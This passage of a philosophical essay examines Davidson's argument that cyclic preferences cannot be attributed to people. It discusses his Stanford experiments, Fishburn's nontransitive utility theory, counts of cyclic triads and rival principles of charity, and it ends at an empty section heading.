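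The cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions every participant was close to perfectly consistent. The experimenters also pooled each participant's choices from all the sessions, assuming that he really preferred whichever option of a pair he had chosen more often. Someone who chose a over b in four sessions and b over a in two would count as preferring a. To the experimenters' surprise, the pooled choices contained almost no cycles.

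Davidson first concluded that a static theory such as Ramsey's could not predict choices accurately, because merely making choices changes later ones. He also thought the participants had apparently held consistent values from the start, and that their choices had gradually come to express these values better. He couldn't find a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

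By his 1971 lecture *Psychology as Philosophy*, Davidson saw the experiment differently. He said it showed how easy it is to interpret people's choices as coherent. When cycles fade although nobody has taught the participants anything, we tend to say that the incoherence was only apparent. When the pooled choices are coherent, we may attribute the remaining cycles to mistakes in perceiving the options or carrying out a decision.

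However, pooling does not make everyone look coherent. Someone who chose at random between each pair of three options would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. Pooling an odd number of sessions would not change that proportion. Someone with a stable cyclic preference who departed from it one time in ten would very probably still show it in the pooled choices. So Davidson and Carlsmith's finding about their participants could have turned out differently.

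The experimenters may not have discovered that the participants had consistent values from the start. Suppose a woman chose at random in the first two sessions and then settled on one ranking, which she followed in the other four. Her choices in those four sessions would be the majority for every pair, so her pooled choices would be coherent even though she had no ranking at first. To rule this out, the experimenters could have checked whether choices in the early sessions predicted those in the later ones. Davidson mentions no such check and gives no figures.

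### The constitutive argument

In the same lecture, Davidson says he doesn't think we can clearly say what should convince us that a man had a cyclic preference at a given time, without a change of mind. His reason is that we can't make good sense of attributing a preference "except against a background of coherent attitudes". He did not lay out his reasoning in steps, but one can assemble it from this lecture and two other essays, *Mental Events* (1970) and *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976):

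1. An observer can attribute a preference to someone only as part of a pattern of attitudes that largely fit together.
2. Whatever choices seem to reveal a cyclic preference, an interpretation without a cycle fits them too.
3. So nothing should convince us that someone has a cyclic preference.
4. So nobody has a cyclic preference.

Davidson supports step 1 with an example of a simple choice. He offers a man an apple and a pear, the man points to the apple, and Davidson records that he has chosen it. This implies that the man meant to point, that he meant his pointing to indicate a choice, and that he believed the thing he pointed to was an apple. If he had believed it was a wax ornament, he would have chosen something else. In *Mental Events*, Davidson goes further and says that an attitude gets its content from its place in a pattern of attitudes. A state with no connection to beliefs about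 fruit, eating or pointing would not be a preference for apples, even a hidden one, because nothing would make it about apples. He therefore thinks that if a person were too confused, their attitudes would lack the content needed for them to be confused about anything.

His support for step 2 comes from his years in the laboratory. If he and his colleagues equated preferring an option with choosing it, decision theory was testable and, as he puts it in the essay on Hempel, "palpably false". But they could always question whether the two were the same. A participant who chose between A and B, and then between B and C, might not have regarded B as the same option both times. She might have thought that a coin's chance of landing heads had changed after five throws, or misunderstood the instructions.

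Davidson's experiment with Jacob Marschak added to these doubts. They measured utilities both by Ramsey's method, which uses gambles, and by how often a participant chose A over B, on the assumption that she chose it more often the more strongly she preferred it. Davidson calls the results "inscrutable", but his main worry was what to say if the two methods disagreed, since he had no independent way of telling which really measured utility. He came to think that one could take such experiments as tests of decision theory, but that it was at least as plausible to assume the theory and take them as tests of how well choices indicate preferences.

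### The comparison with length

Davidson explains the status of transitivity by comparing preference with length. Suppose we test which of two rods is longer by laying them side by side, with one end of each against a wall, and seeing which sticks out farther. Suppose also that the red rod sticks out beyond the blue one, the blue beyond the green, and the green beyond the red. We could respond in several ways, and each response has a counterpart in the case of the woman in the café and her three drinks.

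| Response | Rods | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Give up transitivity | "Longer than" is not transitive, so we can't assign lengths | Preference is not transitive, so we can't assign utilities |
| Give up the test | Sticking out doesn't show that a rod is longer | Choosing a drink doesn't show that she prefers it |
| Question what we compared | The rods stretched or shrank between comparisons | Her tastes changed between choices |

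Davidson thinks we do not have to pick one of these. He thinks transitivity and the other postulates of measurement together help constitute the idea of a rigid object with a length. We keep them because without them we would no longer know what we were measuring, not because we have tested them separately. He makes the same point about weight, saying it is hard to describe an experiment that would persuade us that a was heavier than b, b than c, and c than a.

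Davidson says that the case of preference is "not as extreme" as that of weight, which suggests that he found a cyclic preference somewhat easier to imagine than a cycle of weights. In the essay on Hempel, he also declined to call decision theory necessarily true or true by definition, since he claimed not to understand either description. He called his point "sceptical, and relative". He doubted that we have a clear idea of what would show decision theory to be false, and he thought that we learn little from its axioms compared with the particular beliefs and desires that we attribute.

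His example is President Gerald Ford, who compromises on an energy bill to win favour with voters. If we accept this explanation, we expect Ford to do other things that he thinks will please voters, but we learn almost nothing about what other people will do. Most of what we learn comes from the desire we attribute to Ford, not from a general law that people are rational. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the axioms have no content of their own, since transitivity still rules out some combinations of desires that we could otherwise attribute.

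### Does the argument work?

Step 1 is the most secure part of the argument, but it requires only that a preference have a coherent background, which is less than transitivity. Cyclic preferences can have such a background. The woman in the café could have all the beliefs that a preference among drinks involves even if her rankings of the drinks formed a cycle. In Schumm's example, the agent who compares boxes of ornaments has a reason for each of her preferences, and the preferences still form a cycle.

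The claim that another interpretation always fits is plausible for three choices on three mornings, but less so for a long series. Suppose we offer the woman each pair of drinks twenty times, in random order, and she chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each about eighteen times out of twenty. If she ranked tea over coffee over juice and slipped one time in ten, we would expect her to choose juice over tea about twice, not eighteen times. If we explain her choices by changes of taste instead, we have to suppose that her tastes keep changing to match the random order of our offers. An interpreter can still avoid the cycle by describing the options more finely, so that juice offered with tea counts as a different option from juice offered with coffee, but it is a further question whether this is always legitimate.

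Even if an interpretation without a cycle always fits, that would rule out attributing a cycle only if interpreters had to avoid cycles however implausible the rest of the interpretation became. Davidson's own account of interpretation doesn't require this. In *Mental Events*, he says that we look for a theory on which a person is consistent, believes truths and loves what is good, and that no simple theory will fully satisfy all these aims, so interpreters have to compromise. To keep the woman's preferences transitive, an interpreter might have to suppose that she was repeatedly wrong about what was in the pot, or that her tastes changed for no reason. An interpretation with one cycle might make better sense of her as a whole.

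The move from step 3 to step 4 faces a more basic problem, because it goes from a claim about evidence to a claim about the woman herself. Nothing could now convince us that Ramsey had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, but he may have had an even number. To get from "nothing should convince us that she has a cyclic preference" to "she doesn't have one", we need the further premise that what an interpreter could find out settles all the facts about a person's attitudes.

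This premise is a strong form of interpretationism, and people who reject it need not follow the argument past step 3. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that Karla has definite beliefs whether or not a radical interpreter could discover them. On Elliott's reading, Lewis also allows a man to have a desire that the best interpretation of his own behaviour would leave out. If either view is right, someone might have a cyclic preference that no interpreter could establish. The argument would then support a method of interpretation without showing what people's preferences are like.

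Davidson ends his 1971 lecture by saying that the limits on the social sciences come from our decision to view people as rational agents, not from nature. If so, he can accept that someone might be disposed, all her life, to choose cyclically among three drinks, and deny only that we should call this disposition a preference. An opponent could then agree with him about everything she will do and disagree only about what to call the disposition.

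### A scale for cyclic preferences

The comparison with length suggests a way to reach step 4 without any premise about interpreters. If transitivity is part of what preference is, as it seems to be part of what "longer than" is, a cyclic preference is as impossible as a rod that is longer than itself. But not every comparison works like length, where one rod is longer than another because it has more of something. Among three football teams, A may regularly beat B, B regularly beat C, and C regularly beat A. We can still measure how heavily each team beats another, but we cannot predict all the results by giving each team a single number for its strength.

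The mathematician Peter Fishburn developed a theory of utility on these lines. *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (Fishburn 1988) presents it as one of several alternatives to expected utility theory. Fishburn gives a number to each pair of options rather than to each option. The number φ(a,b) is positive if the agent prefers a to b, negative if she prefers b to a, and zero if she is indifferent. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so φ(b,a) = −φ(a,b).

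A cyclic preference fits this scale without difficulty. If she prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and each preference is equally strong, then

φ(a,b) = φ(b,c) = φ(c,a) = 1.

Ordinary utilities are the special case in which φ(a,b) = u(a) − u(b). The three numbers would then add up to zero, because [u(a) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(c)] + [u(c) − u(a)] = 0. Here they add up to 3, so no ordinary utility function gives them.

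The numbers still measure something. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* credits Fishburn with showing, in 1982, which preferences have a representation of this kind. According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), the theory drops transitivity and independence but keeps much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's structure, and it fixes φ up to multiplication by a positive constant. Doubling every value of φ is therefore like changing from metres to half-metres. If φ(a,b) is twice φ(d,e) on one scale, it is on all of them.

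The theory also makes predictions that could be false. To compare a gamble with another option, we average the values of φ, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose the woman with the cyclic preference above can have c for certain, or toss a coin that gives her a on heads and b on tails. The value of the toss against c is

½φ(a,c) + ½φ(b,c) = ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0,

so she should be indifferent between them. If she clearly preferred one, we would have to revise the numbers or give up the theory. The cycle is therefore part of a larger pattern of preferences, which is what Davidson requires of any preference we attribute.

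*A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle 1987) extended the theory to cases where the agent relies on her own credences. An example from a survey by Fishburn shows why she might have a cyclic preference in such a case. She thinks that exactly one of four events will occur, and that all four are equally likely. She can choose between acts with these payoffs:

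| Act | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| B | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| C | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| D | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

A pays more than B in three of the four equally likely events, as B does against C, C against D, and D against A. Someone who wants whichever of two acts will probably pay more will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. We can represent this by setting φ at 1 when the first prize is larger than the second and −1 when it is smaller, whatever the gap. The value of A against B is then ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) = ½, and the other three comparisons give the same result. Expected utility theory implies that she should be indifferent among all four acts, because each gives the same chance of each prize.

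LaValle and Fishburn (1988) argue in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences* that intelligent people can have good reasons for cyclic preferences in so many settings that a theory of how people ought to choose shouldn't exclude them. Few decision theorists agree. Fishburn (1991) notes in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* that even researchers who study how people actually choose often blame apparent cycles on faulty experiments, careless choices or poor judgement. But someone who thinks the woman's rule is bad can still understand her. She wants more money, knows what each act pays, and applies the same rule every time.

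Davidson could reply that φ describes a cyclic preference only if she has one. The theory takes her preferences as given and doesn't explain how an observer could know that she holds them all at once. Pooling her choices from different sessions doesn't remove this difficulty. Fishburn traces the study of cycles to the Marquis de Condorcet, who found in 1785 that three voters can each have a coherent ranking although the majority's preferences form a cycle. The same can happen to one person over three sessions. Suppose she ranks a over b over c in the first, b over c over a in the second, and c over a over b in the third. Pooling her choices gives a over b, b over c and c over a, each by two to one, even though she never had a cyclic preference.

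But an observer who thinks her preferences are transitive has the same problem. He also needs three choices to find out that she prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, and she may change her mind between them. If the passage of time prevents an observer from ever establishing a cycle, it also prevents him from ever establishing a transitive ranking. Davidson would presumably answer that we presuppose transitivity and don't have to establish it. But then the presupposition alone excludes cycles, and the point about time adds nothing.

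An experimenter can also shorten the time between answers by printing the four comparisons from the table on a single sheet and asking the woman to read all her answers together before she hands it in. If she sees that they form a circle, keeps them and explains her rule, we have little reason to say that she changed her mind. Davidson might ask whether she had understood the questions, but the experimenter can check that too.

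### Is preference a special case?

Patrick Suppes, who had worked with Davidson on the Stanford experiments, thought that Davidson exaggerated the difference between psychology and other sciences. *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (Suppes 1985) discusses a passage in which Davidson returns to the apple and the pear. A man who takes the apple may be choosing the thing on his left, the red thing, or the thing he saw first. Davidson concludes that experimenters can't tell what a person has chosen without a theory of what that person's words mean.

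Suppes replies that there is "nothing special about the case of preference". A physicist who suspects that a certain force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber, a device that makes their tracks visible, has to rule out other causes, and the theory of experimental design helps her do this. A psychologist can do the same by putting the apple on the right, or by offering a green one. He doesn't need a full theory of language to do so, just as the physicist doesn't need a full theory of her own actions in setting up the apparatus. Psychologists also draw definite conclusions about which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer, although animals can't say what they have chosen.

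Nor is it peculiar to psychology that a test can disturb what it tests, as Davidson and Carlsmith's sessions disturbed their participants' preferences. Suppes points out that measurements disturb physical systems too, and that this has a prominent place in quantum mechanics. And psychologists do have theories of hidden changes. In one that Suppes describes, a child learning a mathematical idea either has or hasn't grasped it. On each trial, a child who hasn't yet grasped it has a probability c of doing so, and until then answers correctly with probability p. The probability of a correct answer on trial n is

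1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹.

If p is 0.5 and c is 0.2, this probability is 0.5 on the first trial, 0.6 on the second and 0.68 on the third. Experimenters cannot observe when the child grasps the idea, but they can test the theory against the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. They could try to treat changes of preference the same way, by stating how often people change their minds and checking whether people's choices fit.

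Suppes's examples undermine the step from "other interpretations fit" to "nothing should convince us", because scientists who face rival explanations look for evidence that separates them. The examples don't answer everything Davidson says. In a reply to the philosopher Richard Peters, Davidson says that psychology is distinctive because observers use norms of reasoning when they attribute attitudes. A physicist never asks whether it would be sensible for a particle to move as it does, whereas we often decide what someone wants by asking what it would be sensible to want. But we can use a norm to interpret people without having to conclude that they obey it. A teacher, for example, uses the rules of arithmetic both to follow a pupil's working and to find his mistakes.

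### A working assumption made necessary?

The 1957 book *Decision Making* treated transitivity as an assumption that a participant's choices could refute. Lee calls such assumptions Galilean idealisations, which are simplifications that scientists deliberately adopt to make a problem manageable and can later replace with more accurate assumptions. For example, Newton assumed that the sun was at rest when he derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion, although he knew that the planets pull on it.

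Lee argues that when Davidson's model failed, he turned a useful idealisation into a necessary condition on interpretation. She thinks he didn't need to. The participants' growing consistency gave some support to transitivity, at least in the long run, and he could have said that the model didn't fit every decision. Instead he concluded that nobody could attribute beliefs and desires without assuming that they were largely rational. Lee compares this to how scientists, according to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, adjust a favoured theory to remove any apparent conflict with the evidence.

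This history is only partly convincing. The experiment with Carlsmith favoured transitivity, so Davidson didn't have to protect it from the result. The assumption that failed was that preferences stay the same. In the essay on Hempel, Davidson also traces his doubts to several experiments and declines to call decision theory a necessary truth. He later took a harder line, and Lee quotes a 2001 essay in which he says that a single failure of transitivity would make the whole theory false, just as it would for the theory of length. This would rule out even one cycle in an otherwise coherent person, which goes well beyond his claim that a person's attitudes must largely cohere.

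Whatever Davidson's motives were, they don't show that he was wrong. Lee's more important point is that we may need an assumption to begin an inquiry and still discover that the assumption is false. She takes an example from the German sociologist Max Weber, who recommended explaining a panic on the stock exchange by working out what investors would have done if they had stayed calm, and then using their emotions to explain why they acted differently. The sociologist needs the rational model only as a standard to compare the investors' behavior with. In the same way, an observer could begin by assuming that the woman in the café has transitive preferences and conclude from her choices that she doesn't.

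Davidson would have pointed out that physicists who stop assuming the sun is at rest still have a sun to describe, whereas an observer who gave up every assumption of coherence would have no preferences left to describe. This is a reason to doubt that we could ever find complete incoherence, but not to doubt that we could find a woman whose preferences among three drinks form a circle while the rest of her attitudes make sense.

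## How much incoherence can an interpretable agent have?

Davidson accepted that people are often irrational. In several essays from the late 1970s onwards, he tried to explain how someone can act against his own judgement, or believe something despite his own evidence, and still have beliefs and desires that an observer can identify. His answer allows local incoherence and rules out only wholesale incoherence. How strong the constitutive claim remains depends on how far incoherence can spread before it counts as wholesale, which Davidson thought nobody could settle in advance.

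### The divided mind

Davidson's *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) adapts a case from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and puts it where he found it. This is odd but not irrational, since each action makes sense given what he believed at the time. But suppose he decides on the tram that the danger is too slight to be worth the trouble, and goes back anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia.

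Two simple accounts of such cases explain them away. Plato's Socrates held that nobody knowingly does what he thinks worse, so the man must have changed his mind. Davidson names the other account after Medea, who begs her own hand not to kill her children. On this view, an alien force overpowers the man's will, so he doesn't go back intentionally. Davidson thinks the man goes back intentionally, because of the danger to walkers, while judging that he has better reasons to stay on the tram. As he had argued in an earlier essay, the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent considers best.

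The man weighs his desire to move the branch against the trouble of going back and finds the desire too weak. The desire then makes him ignore his principle of doing what he judges best, although it is no argument against that principle. Davidson thinks many kinds of irrationality work like this, with one mental state causing another without being a reason for it. In wishful thinking, for example, a young man comes to believe he has shapely calves because he would like to have them.

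This sort of causation is ordinary between two people. A gardener who wants his neighbour to come in grows a beautiful flower, and she comes in to look at it. His wish caused her curiosity, but it was not her reason for being curious. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one person if the mind has parts, each more coherent than the whole. The parts needn't be little people, and they may share many beliefs.

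Davidson applies the idea to self-deception in *Deception and Division*. A man who believes he is bald dislikes the thought, looks for evidence against it, and comes to believe he isn't bald without losing the first belief. Because his mind is divided, he never combines the two beliefs. Davidson insists that the man can't believe he is both bald and not bald. If someone seems to accept an open contradiction, the interpreter has made a mistake.

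In *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, Amen tries to answer two objections that the philosopher John Heil made to this theory. Heil thought that the divided mind was implausible once the metaphor was spelled out, and that other models could explain irrationality without it. A further worry is that division makes coherence too easy to find. Suppose the woman in the café has cyclic preferences among her three drinks. If we assign each preference to a different part of her mind, no part contains a cycle. With enough parts, we could divide any set of attitudes into coherent pieces. Davidson avoids this by requiring each part to contain a supporting structure of beliefs, expectations and desires, which a single preference lacks. But then we need to know how much structure is enough.

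In *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, Gibson (2010) argues that a part of the mind could be highly irrational in itself. He describes a module, or functionally separate component, modelled on Freud's wish-fulfilling id. His argument requires only that such a module is scientifically possible, not that Freud was right. Davidson could refuse to call the module's states beliefs and desires, but to avoid begging the question, he would have to show that they explain nothing in the way that beliefs and desires do.

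### Principles that no thinker can wholly lack

In *Incoherence and Irrationality*, Davidson describes walking into his neighbours' house in Princeton by mistake. When his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought she was being unusually kind in his own house, and he assumed his wife had moved the furniture. His belief was absurd, but Davidson doesn't think a false belief is ever irrational by itself. He was irrational only because he violated his own standards, one of which was to look for a new hypothesis when the old one needs strange explanations.

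If irrationality always consists in breaking one's own standards, someone might hope to escape criticism by having none. Davidson replies that every thinker has the basic ones, among which he includes:

- the basic principles of logic;
- the principle of total evidence, which tells us to believe the hypothesis that all our evidence best supports;
- the principle of continence, which tells us to do what we judge best, all things considered;
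- the principles of decision theory.

Having a principle of rationality mostly means thinking and acting in accordance with it, so someone can have one without being able to state it. Nobody could lack these principles altogether, because an attitude gets its content from its place in a pattern of attitudes, as Davidson argued in *Mental Events*.

Davidson admits that his list is not definitive. He says many different backgrounds can make an aberration intelligible, and he doesn't claim to have drawn the line in exactly the right place. So the need for some background of coherence doesn't show that any particular principle on the list must be part of that background.

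### Counting cycles

We can make "largely coherent" more precise by counting. Suppose we offer the woman every pair from a menu of ten drinks and she always chooses one. She makes 45 choices, and the menu contains 120 sets of three drinks. If she tosses a coin each time, on average a quarter of these sets, or 30, will be cyclic.

She can't do much worse than this. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one drink beats the other two. We can therefore count these triples by taking each drink in turn and counting the pairs of drinks that it beats. A drink that beats s others beats s(s − 1)/2 pairs. The total is smallest when she spreads her 45 choices as evenly as possible, with five drinks beating five others each and five drinks beating four. The number of triples without a cycle is then

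5 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 80,

which leaves 40 cycles. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the general formula. Harris and McShane (2024), in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads*, give the maximum as (n³ − 4n)/24 for an even number n of options and (n³ − n)/24 for an odd number.

At least two thirds of the triples are therefore free of cycles whatever she does. As the menu grows, this minimum approaches three quarters, the average proportion for coin-tossing. With 100 drinks there are 161,700 triples. At most 41,650 can be cyclic, and coin-tossing would make 40,425 cyclic on average. If "largely coherent" meant that most triples contain no cycle, anyone who answered every question would qualify, including someone who tossed a coin for each answer.

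Kendall's coefficient of consistency, 1 − T/T_max, corrects for this by comparing the number of cyclic triples, T, with the maximum possible. A perfect ranking scores 1, and choosing between each pair of ten drinks by coin toss scores 1 − 30/40 = 0.25 on average. The University of Tübingen's *Number of circular triads and coefficient of consistency* applies the coefficient to Kendall and Babington Smith's data on a dog that chose between six foods. Five of the twenty triples were cyclic, which is the average for coin-tossing. The maximum is eight, so the dog scored 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

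Yet the dog may not have been choosing at random. It chose meat over every other food except apple, and meat was the only food it passed up for apple. If we reverse its choice of apple over meat, four of the five cycles disappear, leaving only the one among biscuit, pear and cheese. A single mistake can therefore make an agent's choices look generally disordered, although with only fifteen choices, the dog could also have come this close to a consistent ranking by chance.

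Nor does a low count prove that someone has a transitive ranking. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, consider a person who compares two options by sampling each of them once. Suppose the woman recalls one past cup of each drink at random and picks the drink whose cup was better. Coffee always rated 2. Tea rated 4 a third of the time and otherwise 1, and juice rated 3 two thirds of the time and otherwise 0. Coffee then beats tea with probability 2/3, tea beats juice with probability 5/9, and juice beats coffee with probability 2/3. Allowing for cycles in either direction, the chance of a cycle is

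2/3 × 5/9 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 4/9 × 1/3 = 8/27.

Rubinstein and Segal prove that this procedure can't produce cycles among three options any more often than this, so her choices would look transitive more than two thirds of the time even though she has no fixed ranking of the drinks.

The count can also mislead in the other direction. In Fishburn's example of the four acts, the woman prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Her rule is to prefer whichever act will probably pay more, so she is indifferent between A and C and between B and D, since each act in these pairs pays more in two of the four events. Every triple therefore breaks transitivity. For example, she prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Kułakowski (2017) points out in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* that at most two of the four triples can be inconsistent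 when there are no ties, but all four can be when there are ties. Her preferences are as intransitive as preferences among four options can be, yet we understand them well.

The same is true on a larger scale. Suppose there are ten equally likely events and ten acts. Each act pays the same ten prizes, shifted by one event from one act to the next. By her rule, she prefers each act to the next four and is indifferent between acts five places apart. If she has to choose and breaks these ties by tossing a coin, exactly 40 triples are cyclic however the coin falls.

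| How she chooses among ten options | Cyclic triples | Kendall's coefficient | What an observer who knows this can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a ranking | 0 | 1 | All 45 choices |
| By which act will probably pay more | 40 | 0 | 40 choices out of 45 |
| By tossing a coin | 30 on average | 0.25 on average | No choice better than chance |

The coin-tosser has fewer cycles than the woman with the rule, but only the coin-tosser can't be interpreted. So wholesale incoherence depends more on how predictable an agent's choices are than on how many cycles they contain. If the woman ranks the ten drinks, an observer can use the nine choices between neighbours in her ranking to predict the other 36, but if she tosses a coin, seeing 44 choices doesn't help the observer predict the forty-fifth.

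To attribute preferences to a customer, however, we need to predict her choices from what she thinks of the options. If she always takes the cup on the left, she is easy to predict but may have no preference among the drinks. Her incoherence is therefore wholesale when no rule that she could have a reason to follow connects her choices. The boundary is inexact, because rules can hold more or less often and reasons can be better or worse. Ludwig accepts this, comparing "agent" to other vague words.

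### Weaker standards

Several philosophers have proposed standards that are less demanding than Davidson's principle of charity seems to be. Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity in his 1973 paper *Reference, Meaning, and Belief*. Under this principle, we assume that other people's beliefs and desires are related to one another and to the world much as ours are. In his example, a guest called Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul isn't a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. If we wanted to make as many of Paul's beliefs true as possible, we would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. Grandy would instead attribute to Paul a false belief about the man with the water, because anyone in Paul's place might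 make the same mistake.

We can treat incoherence in the same way, and attribute it when we can see how we might have fallen into it ourselves. Davidson is closer to this view than his critics suggest. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, he says we begin by assuming that others are much like ourselves and depart from this as evidence accumulates. But the principle of humanity seems too parochial as a condition for having beliefs at all. Visitors from another planet might make mistakes we could never imagine making and still understand one another without difficulty. It would be strange to conclude that they had no beliefs just because their mistakes were foreign to us.

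Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) bases its standard of rationality on the limits of memory and time. Nobody could check all their beliefs for consistency. A truth table for 138 independent beliefs has 2¹³⁸ lines (about 3.5 × 10⁴¹). Cherniak calculated that a computer couldn't finish it in twenty billion years, even if it checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. He therefore requires only that an agent make some of the inferences, and perform some of the actions, that are appropriate given its beliefs and desires.

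Cherniak and Stephen Stich also imagined people who find our hard inferences easy and our easy ones hard. If such people are possible, no particular inference is compulsory. Ludwig doubts that the idea makes sense, because these people would have to share our concepts. If someone can't infer "the tea is ready" from "the tea and the coffee are ready", it is hard to see how he could have the concept of "and". The word "some" in Cherniak's standard also needs tightening when we apply it to preferences. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin will do what any given ranking recommends about half the time, so the agent must at least do better than chance.

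Daniel Dennett's intentional stance looks stricter. Someone who takes this stance towards something predicts its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances. Stich objected that people's reasoning is not ideal, so if beliefs required ideal rationality, nobody would have any. But if Dennett relaxes the requirement to fit real people, he seems to have no clear account of what to predict. He and Stich discussed a boy who sells lemonade for twelve cents, takes a quarter and gives eleven cents change, when a rational seller would give thirteen. Dennett thought there might be no fact about exactly what the boy believed at that moment, because each belief that would explain the error conflicts with other things he clearly knows.

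Stich thought we can describe such errors easily enough. *Rationality and Charity* (Thagard and Nisbett 1983) quotes him as saying that we can comfortably attribute errors "that we can imagine ourselves making", and that only stranger ones undermine talk of belief. The example of the lemonade seller supports both of them up to a point. We may be unable to say precisely which belief went wrong, but we still know he was trying to give the right change, because he usually does. If he handed every customer a random number of coins, we would doubt that he was giving change at all.

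### Thagard and Nisbett against strong charity

Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett distinguish five versions of the principle of charity, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't favour that interpretation in advance either.
3. Call people irrational only if you have an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing instead.
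4. Call them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call them irrational.

They recommend level 3 and reject levels 4 and 5. One of their arguments is about translation. We may have settled what a speaker's words for "and" and "not" mean by hearing her use them hundreds of times. If she then accepts a single contradiction, it can be more reasonable to believe that she contradicted herself than to revise the whole translation. Their example is Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. He was deliberately challenging the law of non-contradiction, so a translator who made him consistent would miss his point.

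The contemporary philosopher Graham Priest is a better counterexample than Hegel to Davidson's ban on openly contradictory beliefs, because Hegel, as Thagard and Nisbett acknowledge, used "negation" and "contradiction" in special senses. Priest holds that the sentence "This sentence is not true" is both true and not true, knows that this is a contradiction, and gives detailed reasons for accepting it. His critics think he is wrong, but they have little trouble understanding him, since he reasons carefully about everything else. If even this ban has exceptions, a ban on every cyclic preference looks much harder to defend.

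Thagard and Nisbett's evidence from psychology concerns errors of inference. In one study, many people thought that unusual proportions of boys were equally likely at a hospital with about 15 births a day and one with about 45. But if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days at the small hospital and only about 7 per cent at the large one. Thagard and Nisbett think people make such errors because they don't know certain statistical rules or can't apply them. To protect the assumption of rationality, an interpreter would have to invent a separate factor that interfered with people's reasoning for each error, and this explanation would soon be more complicated than the hypothesis that people use simpler rules.

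Thagard and Nisbett are more cautious about choices, which are harder to judge because almost any choice could be reasonable given some unnoticed belief or desire. A critic can always say that people who bet badly are maximising their amusement or self-esteem. Thagard and Nisbett reply that we shouldn't have to accept such explanations without independent evidence. A strong principle of charity would also shield decision theory from criticism and discourage anyone from teaching people to choose better.

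Ludwig replies that such experiments depend on the coherence they seem to put in doubt. To find that someone has misjudged the two hospitals, we have to assume that she understood the question, believed that one hospital was larger, and meant to give her honest opinion. Ernest Sosa, whom Ludwig cites, adds that falling short of an ideal standard doesn't make people irrational, just as falling short of superhuman eyesight doesn't make them blind.

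Both sides can be right, because the five levels concern how readily we should call a particular belief or choice irrational, whereas Davidson's claim concerns how many such lapses an interpretable person could have. Davidson himself says that we often find others irrational and are justified in doing so. Level 3 even fits his view, because an account of what someone is doing instead of following the norm usually credits her with other beliefs and aims. But Thagard and Nisbett are right to reject any inference from the claim that people must be largely coherent to the conclusion that a particular apparent error can't be real. Whether the woman has a cyclic preference among three drinks is an empirical question, even if whether she has any coherent attitudes is not.

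### Which axioms could be constitutive?

If an agent must be somewhat coherent to be interpretable, we can ask whether she must satisfy any particular axiom. One test is whether we could understand someone who violates it.

Independence fails this test. People break it in Allais's problem because they like certainty. We know what they believe about the tickets and what they want from them, and most of us can feel the appeal of their choices. Thagard and Nisbett suggest that some departures from expected utility may show that the theory needs revising as a standard of rationality. An axiom can hardly be part of what it is to have preferences if sensible people break it in a way that others predict and sympathise with.

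An interpretable agent's preferences can also be incomplete. We understand someone who can't say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda, and we can attribute many other preferences to her without attributing any ranking of these two losses.

Transitivity is the hardest case, but Davidson himself gives an example that counts against including it. In *Incoherence and Irrationality*, he imagines someone choosing between a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant prefers the large house to the medium one because it costs only a little more, and the medium one to the small one for the same reason. But he prefers the small house to the large one, because $400 is too much to pay for the extra space. Offered all three, he would take the large one. Davidson imagines objecting that it is irrational to let the medium house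 affect the choice between the other two, but admits, "I may have trouble explaining why this is irrational."

He concludes that he shouldn't have tried to persuade the tenant to accept decision theory, since everyone already subscribes to it. But the tenant he has described has a cyclic preference, and we understand him very well. An interpreter could remove the cycle by treating "the large house when the medium one is available" as a separate option, but we can see why the tenant prefers what he does without doing this.

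Attributing preferences to someone seems to require something looser than any of the three axioms. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must have some tendency to choose tea when she thinks she can have either, and her preference must make sense alongside at least some of her other attitudes. Many combinations of the axioms could meet these conditions if each axiom held much of the time. Constitutive rationality therefore gives us no reason to expect people to satisfy transitivity or independence in any given experiment, or to explain away their failures to do so.

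### Can a constitutive principle be a norm?

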